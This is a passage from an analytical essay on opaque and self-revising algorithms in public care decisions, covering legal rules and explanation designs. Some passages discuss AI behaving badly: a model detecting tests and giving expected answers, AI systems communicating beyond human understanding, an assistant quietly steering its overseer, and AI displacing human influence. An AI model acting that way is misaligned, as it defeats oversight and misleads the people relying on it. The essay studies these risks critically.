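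Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms made it far easier to publish and organise, yet people came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that reviews content decisions much as a court would. In Abiri's view, such a body can help justify how a company moderates speech, but not the company's power to do so.

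The example is suggestive, but it doesn't separate legitimacy from performance as cleanly as he needs. Many critics of social media also thought the platforms were doing harm, so their distrust may have been a judgment about results. And if legitimacy is a belief, plausible but false reasons could produce it, just as they could produce trust in explanations. Stable government needs widespread acceptance, but that acceptance cannot show that an authority has treated Ana properly.

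Still, Abiri's demands are fairly modest. He does not think anyone must be able to analyze every output. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, an authority could publish stable principles that state what its system is for and what it will not do, send short letters with reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

### When everyone's system serves its own user

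If engineers solved the alignment problem for individuals, everybody could have an AI assistant that faithfully does what they want. Some AI safety researchers argue that this would not keep society understandable and might make it less so. Millions of these assistants would make deals and react to each other faster than people could follow, and the public would find it harder to hold the economy to account.

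This could happen in home care. Imagine 100 applicants who each need ten hours a week, and an authority with exactly 1,000 hours to give. Ninety applicants use AI assistants that describe their difficulties as vividly as possible, so they appear to need twelve hours. The other ten write their own letters and appear to need ten. The claims come to 1,180 hours, so the authority cuts them all by the same proportion. The applicants with assistants get about 10.2 hours each and the others about 8.5.

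Every assistant has served its user well. If the last ten applicants then get assistants too, everyone is back to ten hours, and the only lasting change is that the authority can no longer tell from an application how much help anyone needs.

On this argument, a system has to be good for its user, and other people have to be able to see that it is fair to them. Otherwise they will fight over what it is doing and buy stronger systems of their own for protection. An assistant might, for example, attach a record that separates what Ana said from what the software added, which the authority could check.

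One objection is that a truly loyal assistant would do this anyway, because Ana wants to live in a society that she can understand and influence. She probably does, but she also wants her fourteen hours this year, and if she alone held back, she would lose care without making the system any clearer. The applicants would need a common rule, as countries do when they disarm.

### When institutions no longer need people

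The comparison with markets has a deeper weakness. The cannery's owner doesn't understand the price of tin, but that price depends largely on what human buyers want and can afford. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could slowly break this connection without a sudden takeover or a plan by the machines to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long without failing. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen them run without people.

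In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. People can buy coffee because they earn money from work that others need. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of the money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. Strikes also lose their force. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would fall behind faster competitors, so even managers who disliked the change would feel pressure to go along with it.

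People could lose influence over the state in the same way. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think than one that taxes their wages. AI would also give governments more influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. Companies could use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation, and each loss of influence could make the next more likely.

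People might lose influence over the economy without feeling any poorer. Suppose an economy triples in size while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages stay the same (60% of 100 and 20% of 300 are both 60), but most of what the economy does no longer depends on what workers earn or want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

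This is an argument about incentives, not a measured trend. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If they are right, labour's past share of GDP is a poor guide to its future share.

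Another possible reply is that people without economic power can keep their place in a society if its laws and customs protect them. Ana earns no wages and could not go on strike, yet she still has a pension and a claim to care. But the laws that protect her exist in countries whose governments depend on working voters, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Nobody knows how well that protection would last if almost everyone were in Ana's position.

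So the signals and choices that made markets tolerable would not be enough alone. People could keep checking prices and switching suppliers while the economy as a whole responded less and less to what they wanted, and they would need some understanding of the larger system even to notice this.

### Losing interest in understanding

In an article in *Science* in June 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL in Switzerland, warned that people's understanding of AI systems is shrinking. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes several causes. Companies now use AI systems to design and refine other AI systems, so performance can improve while people know less about why. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. Interactional opacity arises when AI systems communicate with each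 other in ways that drift away from human language, which the systems would still understand but people would not.

Another concern is a growing imbalance. A system that works with someone every day for years can build a detailed picture of that person's fears and need to belong, while the person learns little about the system. Tests may help less than they used to, because a model that detects a test could give the answers its examiners expect.

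Horvitz and West think that partial understanding of an AI system is valuable if it helps people catch risks early, and they don't demand that anyone understand every parameter. They want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that humans can examine. They also warn of a "more subtle" danger, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

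That is compatible with Whitehead's remark about progress, though it sounds like the opposite. It does no harm if the cannery's manager never thinks about mining, because mining engineers do. The danger comes when nobody is left who could find out what went wrong. Schliesser notes that the skills needed to deal with such failures may become scarce as people stop practising them. An office can keep its officials in practice by having them decide some cases unaided, but nobody has an obvious duty to do this for a whole society.

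### Direction without comprehension

The hopeful reply is that people can control things they do not understand in detail. Shareholders own airlines without knowing how to fly, and ministers run health services without knowing how to perform surgery. *What Success Might Look Like* takes this idea to its limit. The essay presents its story as a goal, not a prediction, and assumes that people have solved the main technical and political problems.

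The essay's central character, Alice, runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, works at a level far beyond her. Each morning a copy of SuperMind called Bob presents the company's research to her in models she can explore and question. She can never grasp the details, but she learns how the work will affect people and what she has to decide. An international body led by humans sets the rules for all powerful AI systems, and humans can change the systems' values when they want to. The essay compares Alice to a consumer, who can't make any of the products she uses but can often tell when one doesn't work.

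The consumer comparison works for things like Ana's heart drug, whose effects she can feel. But consumers are bad at noticing slow or hidden damage, such as a chemical that causes illness after twenty years. They rely on scientists for that, and in Alice's world the scientists are AI systems too.

Shareholders can also check their impressions against accounts from outside auditors and compare the company's results with those of rival firms. They can replace the managers with others who can do the job. Alice, however, gets her picture of the company from Bob, and the essay says that AI controls people's information about the outside world in general.

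Alice's morning would be the same whether Bob was faithful or quietly steered her towards the decisions it preferred. Either way, she would ask good questions, see impressive models and choose between options that made sense to her. A faithful Bob would give her a real kind of control, because the company would do something different if she wanted something different. But that control would depend entirely on Bob's character, which she could not check herself.

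*What Success Might Look Like* admits that Charlie, the human officer who questions Bob every day, could not catch an AI that meant to deceive him. Other AI systems, built by a different company, are supposed to do that. A footnote compares Bob's feelings about humans to those of a parent who plays with a child and lets the child make all the decisions. The child controls the game only as long as the parent is willing, and has no control over the household.

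The essay also says that the system would eventually fail if everyone in Alice's position stopped making an effort. But the AI would manage well for a long time without her effort, so she would have little reason to keep trying except a sense of duty. Horvitz and West fear this loss of interest. The essay's main answers are that Bob would be annoyed with her and might complain, and that the international body would police the problem.

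People's control over a system they don't understand is more secure when they can judge its results in their own terms, get their information from another source, and replace the system if they don't like what they find. A town council could meet those conditions with office B's model today. Councillors might decide that no applicant should have to skip meals, send nurses to a random sample of homes to find out whether anyone does, and cancel the contract if the numbers are bad. They wouldn't need to know what a decision tree is, but they would need nurses who could still assess a person without the model, and another way of setting the hours once the contract had ended.

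## What the law requires

Unlike a town council, Ana can't cancel the contract for office B's model, so what she can do about her eleven hours depends on the law. Some courts and legislatures restrict systems that change their own rules, while others allow such systems but give the person affected a right to an explanation. The test for each rule is whether it would help Ana discover that her file still lists a neighbour who has moved away, and then get her hours corrected.

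### The object formula

Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. Drawing on Kant, the jurist Günter Dürig argued in the 1950s that the state violates dignity when it reduces a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted this "object formula". In 1969 the court relied on it to hold that the state may not catalogue a person's whole personality, but it allowed the survey questions at issue, which were about a woman's holidays and which she had refused to answer.

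In 1970, in a case about secret wiretapping, the court admitted that the formula could give only general guidance. People are often objects of the law, since they have to obey it whether or not they want to. A violation of dignity requires more, such as treatment that calls into question a person's standing as someone with rights.

In its 1983 judgment on the national census, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court connected dignity to personal data. It recognised a right to decide, in principle, how others may use information about oneself. The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them are not free to plan and decide for themselves. In a 2023 case about police software, it warned that self-learning systems can move away from what people programmed, making their results harder and harder to trace.

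Ana could base an argument on the object formula, but the formula alone would not give her a remedy. A court would be unlikely to hold that eleven hours of care from an opaque model shows contempt for her as a person. The formula matters mostly through the more specific rules it helped inspire.

### France's bar on self-revising algorithms

The rule most directly relevant to adaptation comes from France. In 2018 the French parliament voted to let public authorities make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. A group of senators referred the bill to the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review a law before it takes effect. They objected that authorities would no longer assess each person's situation themselves. They were especially worried about "self-learning" algorithms, which might revise the rules they apply and so, the senators argued, in effect make regulations. The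 authority would then not know which rules had produced a decision, and nobody could publish them in advance.

In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, the judges upheld the bill but read it narrowly. An authority may use an algorithm to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller, the body responsible for the system, has defined in advance. On that reading the authority gives away no power to make rules. It must also meet three conditions:

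- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If secrecy prevents this, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which then has to reconsider without relying on the algorithm alone. If the case reaches a court, the judge can demand the algorithm's features too.
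- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, which includes data about health.

In response to the senators' main worry, the judges held that the controller must have enough command of the algorithm, and of how it changes, to explain to the person in detail and in intelligible form how the algorithm handled their case. They therefore ruled that an authority may not decide solely by algorithms that can revise their own rules without the controller's "control and validation".

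The decision allows a system to adapt its results to each applicant, as an income tax does, if somebody fixed the rules beforehand. It excludes a system that rewrites its rules while in use. A care formula that changed its own amounts every night would fail, however simple it was. A model of 500 decision trees might pass if the authority froze it and validated each new version.

Whether the frozen model would pass depends on what validation involves. Suppose a manager approves each version after checking that it makes fewer errors than the last. She knows the new rules work better on average but not what they are, so she could not explain Ana's result in detail. Such a check can hardly be enough, because the judges derived the bar from the duty to explain.

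The wording of that duty matches an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. The amendment's stated purpose was to stop authorities from making decisions with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, such as deep learning. If courts follow that purpose, the French rule bars authorities from basing a decision solely on any opaque model, of which self-revising models are the clearest case. The Conseil's own text does not state so broad an exclusion.

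The words "sole basis" also limit the rule. If an official confirms each result, the decision is no longer fully automated, at least formally. An alternative considered in the Sénat would have allowed automation only for strictly applying legal rules to facts already established in some other way. Under that version, a computer could have added up Ana's points once an assessor had recorded what she can do, but it could not have estimated her needs.

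For Ana, the condition about health data matters more than the one about self-revision. Office B's model uses her diagnoses, so it could not be the sole basis of her award even if it never revised itself. The same rule probably applies to a computerised version of office A's points table, since her difficulty with stairs is a fact about her health. French law would therefore require a person to take part in the decision, but it would not guarantee that the person understood the model.

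Later developments have mostly built on the decision. A 2016 law already required authorities to mention their use of an algorithm, and the Sénat's rapporteur proposed that any decision lacking this mention be void, to encourage compliance. Parliament adopted this sanction for fully automated decisions, with effect from July 2020.

That same year, a students' union challenged a law that shielded from disclosure the algorithms universities use to sort applications (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*). The judges upheld the law but required each university to publish its criteria after admissions closed and to state how far it had used algorithms. This helps a rejected applicant complain but comes too late to help them prepare. The Conseil constitutionnel's file for a 2023 case still listed the 2018 decision among the precedents on algorithms.

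### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as authorities. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

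An obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to split the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

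If the lender alone had made the decision, nobody would have had to give OQ a useful explanation. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have had to explain it because it had decided nothing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, closed this gap when it held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law commentary site, notes that it was not clear that a score could count as a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. The result could therefore differ if the evidence showed that people used a score differently.

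The same reasoning could apply to office B. If an official signs every award but changes the model's number in only three cases out of a hundred, the number looks much like the decision. Such a high rate of agreement would give a court reason to ask what she does before signing, though it wouldn't prove that the number is the decision, because a careful official might agree with a good model nearly every time.

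If the model's number determines the decision, the authority needs a law that permits this and protects applicants. Because the model uses health data, the authority also needs either Ana's explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. If the official really decides for herself, Article 22 does not apply, and Ana may lose the right to an explanation that goes with it.

### What counts as an explanation

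Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. For years it was unclear how much information this required. The case that clarified it began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that her credit was not good enough.

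Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information it sent also showed her with very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information she would need. The expert's list included the facts used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had produced over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true.

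In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that CK, the person seeking an explanation, had "a genuine right to an explanation". However complex the system, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Simply sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A national court could find it enough for the company to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

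The judges' practical reason for this was that people cannot properly use their right to comment on a decision and contest it unless they know why it was made. This is close to the philosophers' argument from self-advocacy and sets a similar limit. The explanation has to be good enough to argue with, but it need not show an engineer how the model works.

Under this standard, office B could write to Ana that its records show a neighbour helping her, and that she would have received fourteen hours without this entry. She would see the mistake at once, and the GDPR separately entitles her to see her data and have errors corrected. Of the rules considered here, this one probably suits her problem best.

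But how much the applicant learns depends on which change the office chooses to report. With 300 facts about each applicant, the office could alter any one of 300 facts or any of 44,850 pairs. It might tell Ana, truthfully, that one more hospital stay would have brought her up to twelve hours. That would meet the description of an explanation but leave the mistake about the neighbour hidden. The judgment gives no rule for choosing among changes, although the requirement to show which data the office used should make it harder to leave the neighbour out altogether. The office also doesn't have to justify taking into account the facts it reports, such as Ana's postcode.

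The French and European standards also differ slightly, since the French standard calls for detail and the European one for brevity. An office could probably satisfy both by sending a short letter and providing a fuller account on request.

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not settle the question in advance, but it did not give CK a right to see everything. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores the expert had asked for. Ana might therefore receive a short explanation whose truth only a judge could check, which seems a fair compromise if a judge does check it.

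### A new right with an uncertain date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU for organisations that use AI, explains that the article applies even when a human makes the decision on the basis of the system's output. Ana's official therefore could not avoid it by showing that she had thought carefully about the model's number. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system, rather than the company that built it, for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services.

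It is unclear when Ana could use this right. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed part of it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules that classify listed uses as high-risk, and the duties that follow, now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which is not among the exceptions in *Article 113*, the Act's timetable as amended.

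On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply, so Ana could probably get little from it before December 2027.

Ana might have to wait longer, because a high-risk system already in use by that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If office B keeps its current model, Ana could be 83 before she benefits from the right. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design. If it does, an adaptive system would come under the Act sooner than one that stays the same.

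The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, amends only the AI Act and the rules on aviation and machinery, so Article 22 of the GDPR is unchanged and both CJEU judgments still apply. A separate bill, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This clarification would matter more to people applying for credit than to Ana, who has no contract with the authority.

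### Arkansas, where a fixed formula was opaque

The United States has no general federal right like these, but its Constitution forbids states to take away a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare benefits as something like property. Before stopping them, an authority must tell the recipient why and offer a hearing. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

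The cuts to home care in Arkansas show why such rules matter even without machine learning. The state's 2016 algorithm was a fixed formula that gave each group of people a set amount of care, yet the people affected could not find out why their care had changed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of help a week. As The Verge reported in 2018, the algorithm cut this to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why. The lawsuits that followed uncovered errors in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy.

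Those errors could be found by obtaining the rules and comparing them with what the software did, without any new method for interpreting models. Nobody outside the system could do that until lawyers for the disabled residents forced access to the rules. This is strong evidence against treating opacity as a problem of adaptive systems alone. A rule against self-revising algorithms, like the French one, would not have helped Dobbs, but the French conditions on disclosure and health data would have.

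The residents also sued in federal court, arguing that the state's notices violated the due process clause by not explaining the cuts. The state court barred the algorithm in 2018 only because the state had not given proper public notice. Its ruling protected everyone the algorithm affected, including people who had never complained, but it did not give anyone a right to understand their own result, and it left the state free to introduce another formula after proper notice.

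In 2016, a federal court in Idaho found that the formula the state used to set care budgets for disabled adults was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had at first tried to keep the formula secret. A clear explanation of each result would not have cured the violation, because the formula itself was at fault.

Ana would have a weaker case than Dobbs in an American court, because due process most clearly protects people from losing help they already receive, and she is applying for the first time. If the authority gave her fourteen hours and a later model cut them to eleven, her case would be much stronger.

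### A looser rule in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, most of these decisions no longer have to fit one of three exceptions. An organisation may generally let a machine decide alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated unless a human was meaningfully involved, so having someone sign off without thought should not be enough to avoid these duties.

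The Act replaces a rule that prevented many automated decisions with one that relies on people to object after a decision is made. This changes less for Ana, because tighter limits still apply to health data.

Older case law would also support her. In 2010 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Mrs Savva, an elderly woman whose London council had used a points system to help set her care budget. The judges accepted the system as a starting point but held that the council had to give adequate reasons for the final sum. It could do this briefly by listing the services Mrs Savva needed, the time allowed for each and the assumed hourly cost.

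A list like that for Ana might allow seven hours for washing and dressing, four for meals and none for shopping. She would ask about the shopping, and the council would have to defend its answer. Such a list comes closer to a justification than anything in data protection law. Office B would also struggle to produce one, because its model returns eleven hours as a single number. Officials could invent a breakdown that added up to eleven, but to give an honest one they would have to assess her themselves.

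### How the rights work in practice

The best-documented attempt to use the right to an explanation is discouraging. CK complained to the Austrian regulator, which sided with her, and in October 2019 a court confirmed in a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. But when she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. The CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025, more than five years later, and left the Austrian court to work out what the company still had to tell her. Few people would go on that long over a €10 phone contract, and Ana, who needed help with washing, could not have waited that long.

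Uber drivers in the Netherlands had a similar experience. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in dismissing some of them had been little more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. A court later imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied. The drivers had support from an organisation that specialised in such requests.

Public authorities do not always comply either. The proposal in France to void decisions that do not mention the use of an algorithm suggests that the duty to mention it was not working well by itself. A French report on complaints about public algorithms, available from Vie publique, describes potentially systemic difficulties, notably in Affelnet, which assigns pupils to schools. It notes continuing doubts about how much humans contribute to decisions that authorities call "partially automated",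 and about the kind of explanation people receive.

All these examples come from disputes and complaints, so they overrepresent failures. But they show that people with a legal right to an explanation can wait a very long time for one when an organisation resists.

A deeper objection is that such rights leave individuals to repair a fault in a system. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, a problem they called the "transparency fallacy". Suppose a faulty weight in office B's model takes three hours from each of 1,000 applicants. If one in ten asks for an explanation, half of those notice the problem and half of those succeed in a challenge, 25 of the 1,000 get their hours back. Unless somebody connects those 25 cases, the weight stays as it is.

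The AI Act's timetable makes this worse for now. The EU postponed organisations' duties to test and document high-risk systems in advance, but the individual right to an explanation kept its original date, at least on paper. Some of the Act's tools don't depend on individuals. Under the amended version, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which can demand them from the organisation that built or uses it. An equality body could use these documents to look for a faulty weight that no single applicant would recognise.

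But inspections can miss errors too. An inspector who tested office B's model on Ana's file might find that it worked exactly as intended, because nothing in the file shows that the neighbour has gone. Only Ana, or someone who talks to her, knows that. Individual rights are therefore hard to replace as a way to correct wrong facts, even though they are a weak remedy for a wrong rule.

The law could still make these rights much less of a burden to use. In most of these systems, Ana has to know that a right exists and then ask. The law could instead require the authority to send every applicant, with the result, a list of the main facts it relied on and a telephone number for corrections. Ana would then only need to notice that one line was out of date.

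## Designs meant to keep both adaptation and understanding

A list of the facts in her file would let Ana spot the neighbour who has moved away, but it would not show how many hours she had lost because of the mistake or help her challenge the rule that made a neighbour matter. An interpretable model can do some of this when the data are tables of facts. Other designs keep the opaque model and add things around it that people can understand, change who controls the software, or teach people what the software has learned.

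### The nearest record with a different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest telling people what would have to be different for them to get the result they want. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that they earn £30,000 and would have got the loan if they had earned £45,000. This counterfactual explanation tells the applicant how the result depends on facts about them, without the bank having to describe the inside of the model.

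Let x be the person's record, f(x) the model's result and y′ the result the person wants. The software searches for an altered record x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part is a penalty for missing the wanted result, and d is the distance between the two records. The software keeps raising λ, the weight of the penalty, until the altered record gives a result close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as

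d(x, x′) = sum over all facts k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ (the median absolute deviation) is how far a typical person lies from the middle value of fact k. A change therefore counts for less if people differ widely on that fact.

Suppose office B's model were simple enough to write down:

hours = 8 + 0.75 × heart score + flights of stairs − hours of unpaid help.

Ana's file gives her a heart score of 4 out of 10, three flights of stairs and three hours of help from the neighbour. She gets 8 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 11 hours. She could reach fourteen if any one of these facts were different:

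| Fact | In her file | Needed for 14 hours | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart score | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Flights of stairs | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Hours of unpaid help | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The software settles on the change to her heart score because no combination of changes is nearer. With λ at 1 it stops at a record worth 13 hours and 40 minutes, and with λ at 10 it comes within two minutes of fourteen hours. The office would then write to Ana that she would have got fourteen hours if her heart condition had been much worse. This is true, but she can't act on it, and it leaves the mistake about the neighbour hidden.

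If the MAD for unpaid help were 2 instead of 1, that change would have a distance of only 1.5, and the letter would mention the neighbour. So whether Ana finds the mistake depends on a technical choice about how to measure distance. If more than half of all applicants live on the ground floor, the MAD for stairs is zero, so the suggested measure can't be calculated and the office has to pick another scale.

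Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance open and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by whether the person could make the change. This helps someone who is planning, but someone checking a file also needs to see the facts they can't change, because those can be wrong too. It would be better for Ana if the office had to report every fact that substantially lowered her hours, which in this small model is only the unpaid help.

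A counterfactual explanation can be informative even when it proposes an impossible change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using a dataset known to produce bias against black students. For two black students, the smallest change that produced an average predicted grade combined a higher exam score with a change of race to white. Students cannot change their race, but the result shows that the prediction depended on it. Race may still have affected a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

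The method doesn't limit how adaptive the model can be. But a counterfactual explains what caused a decision without justifying it, and it may no longer hold after the office retrains the model.

### A published core with room to adapt

An authority could instead split the decision in two. A published formula would guarantee a number of hours, and the model could only add to it. If the authority used the care formula described earlier, the award would be

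award = core + min(cap, max(0, model − core)),

where the core is the formula's result and the cap is the most that the model can add.

With the neighbour still in her file, Ana's core is twelve hours: six basic hours, three for the stairs and three for her fall. The model returns eleven, but she still gets twelve. She can see that she got no hours for shopping, and once she corrects the entry, her core rises to fourteen. If the model then processes her letter about her bad days and returns sixteen, she gets sixteen, provided the cap is at least two. She may never find out exactly why she got the last two hours, but the opaque model cannot reduce her hours below fourteen.

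This division fits Vredenburgh's view that opacity is harder to accept when a system distributes entitlements than when it distributes benefits nobody is entitled to. It also lets people plan. For example, if a published limit prevented the office from cutting anyone's award by more than an hour a year without a visit, Ana, who now has fourteen hours, could count on at least thirteen next year even if the office replaced its model.

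This design gives some people fewer hours than they need and others more. With a cap of three extra hours, someone whose core is eight hours and who needs fifteen gets eleven, unless an official can go above the cap. Someone whose core is fourteen and who needs nine keeps all fourteen, and the five surplus hours have to be funded or taken from other people.

A larger core leaves less to the model but uses more hours. Suppose an authority has 1,000 hours for 100 applicants who all get the same result from the formula. Half of them need eight hours and half need twelve. A perfect model acting alone would give each person the right amount and use exactly 1,000 hours. With a core of ten hours, the first group gets ten each and the second gets twelve, for a total of 1,100. To stay within 1,000, the authority has to lower the core to eight, and the model then decides a third of the hours of the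 people who need most.

Adapting only in a person's favour is also harder when resources are scarce. If the authority has a fixed budget, giving one applicant two extra hours means another can't have them. The second applicant has as much reason to ask for an explanation as if the model had cut her award directly. The design works better for things one person can have without anyone else losing them, such as letters in larger print or a choice of visiting times.

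### Building in a way to challenge the result

Regulators increasingly require that people be able to contest automated decisions. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Walsh, Leihn and colleagues, 2025) calls contestability an "empty promise" in explainable AI, because the field had no formal definition of it and no algorithm that guaranteed it. *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* (Metikos, 2024) argues that developers have to prepare for challenges when they design a system, because a right to an explanation achieves little without the technical and organisational means of giving one.

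*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines what people need to challenge AI that assists judges. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, predicts the outcome of cases but gives only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system, sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law and gives reasons for each one. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that an explanation should be specific to the case, faithful to what the system did, and understandable to the person who receives it.

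The demand for faithfulness is the most disputed. If the point of a challenge is to let people take part as rational agents, plausible reasons might be enough, as they are when a human judge gives them. Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that someone with an unfaithful explanation may challenge factors that barely affected the decision. A friendly but false explanation can also act as a "procedural sedative", leaving people feeling fairly treated while an injustice continues.

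Who answers the challenge seems to matter, because an explanation has to be faithful to whatever will decide the case next. Suppose office B tells Ana that her stairs decided the result, when the neighbour did. She spends a fortnight getting a doctor's letter about the stairs, the office runs the model again, and the number stays at eleven. But if an official decides the challenge afresh and gives reasons they would act on, Ana can argue with those reasons whatever happened inside the model.

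Ana might also have quite different complaints, and each needs its own information and its own person to answer it:

- **A fact is wrong.** To say that the neighbour has moved, she has to see the entry and what it did to her hours. A clerk can check it by telephone, correct it and run the model again.
- **The software misread her.** She wrote that she no longer goes down to the post box, and the summary says she has stopped sending letters. She needs to see the summary next to her own words, and an official has to read both.
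- **The rule is bad.** If she thinks stairs should count for more, she needs to know why the authority gave them so little weight. Neither the clerk nor the official can change that, so the challenge has to reach the people who set the rule, and they have to reply.

None of this stops the system from adapting, though the office must keep a copy of the model it used. Challenges may also make a system more accurate. Suppose an opaque model is right in 92% of cases and nobody can challenge it effectively. A simpler model is right in 90%, but challenges correct a third of its mistakes and overturn none of its correct results. The simpler model is then right in about 93% of cases.

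That depends on people making challenges, which is less of a problem if the office does some of the work itself. If Ana's entry was out of date, others probably are too, so the office could find every applicant whose record of a neighbour's help is more than a year old and ask whether the help continues. It could also wait to subtract hours for unpaid help until the applicant has confirmed the help.

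### An assistant that explains or negotiates

People with a complicated complaint usually look for someone who understands the subject. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) argues that designers should plan for lawyers to act as go-betweens when they build systems whose decisions people can contest. Few lawyers would take on a case about three hours of care a week, but an AI assistant could do so very cheaply.

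Ana's assistant could read her file aloud and ask her whether each entry was still true. If the office allowed it, the assistant could also run the office's model on her record with one entry removed at a time, which would take only 300 runs for 300 facts. This would remove the main weakness of counterfactual explanations, because Ana and her assistant would choose which changes to look at. To keep applicants from using the same access to find out which lies would help them most, the office would have to set some limits, such as letting them remove entries but not invent them.

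But the assistant is probably a language model, and Ana understands it no better than she understands office B's model. If she needs a second assistant to check the first, she will need a third to check the second. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention a British asylum case in which a barrister used Microsoft Copilot, which cited legal authorities that did not exist. The client depended on the barrister, who depended on software that neither of them could inspect.

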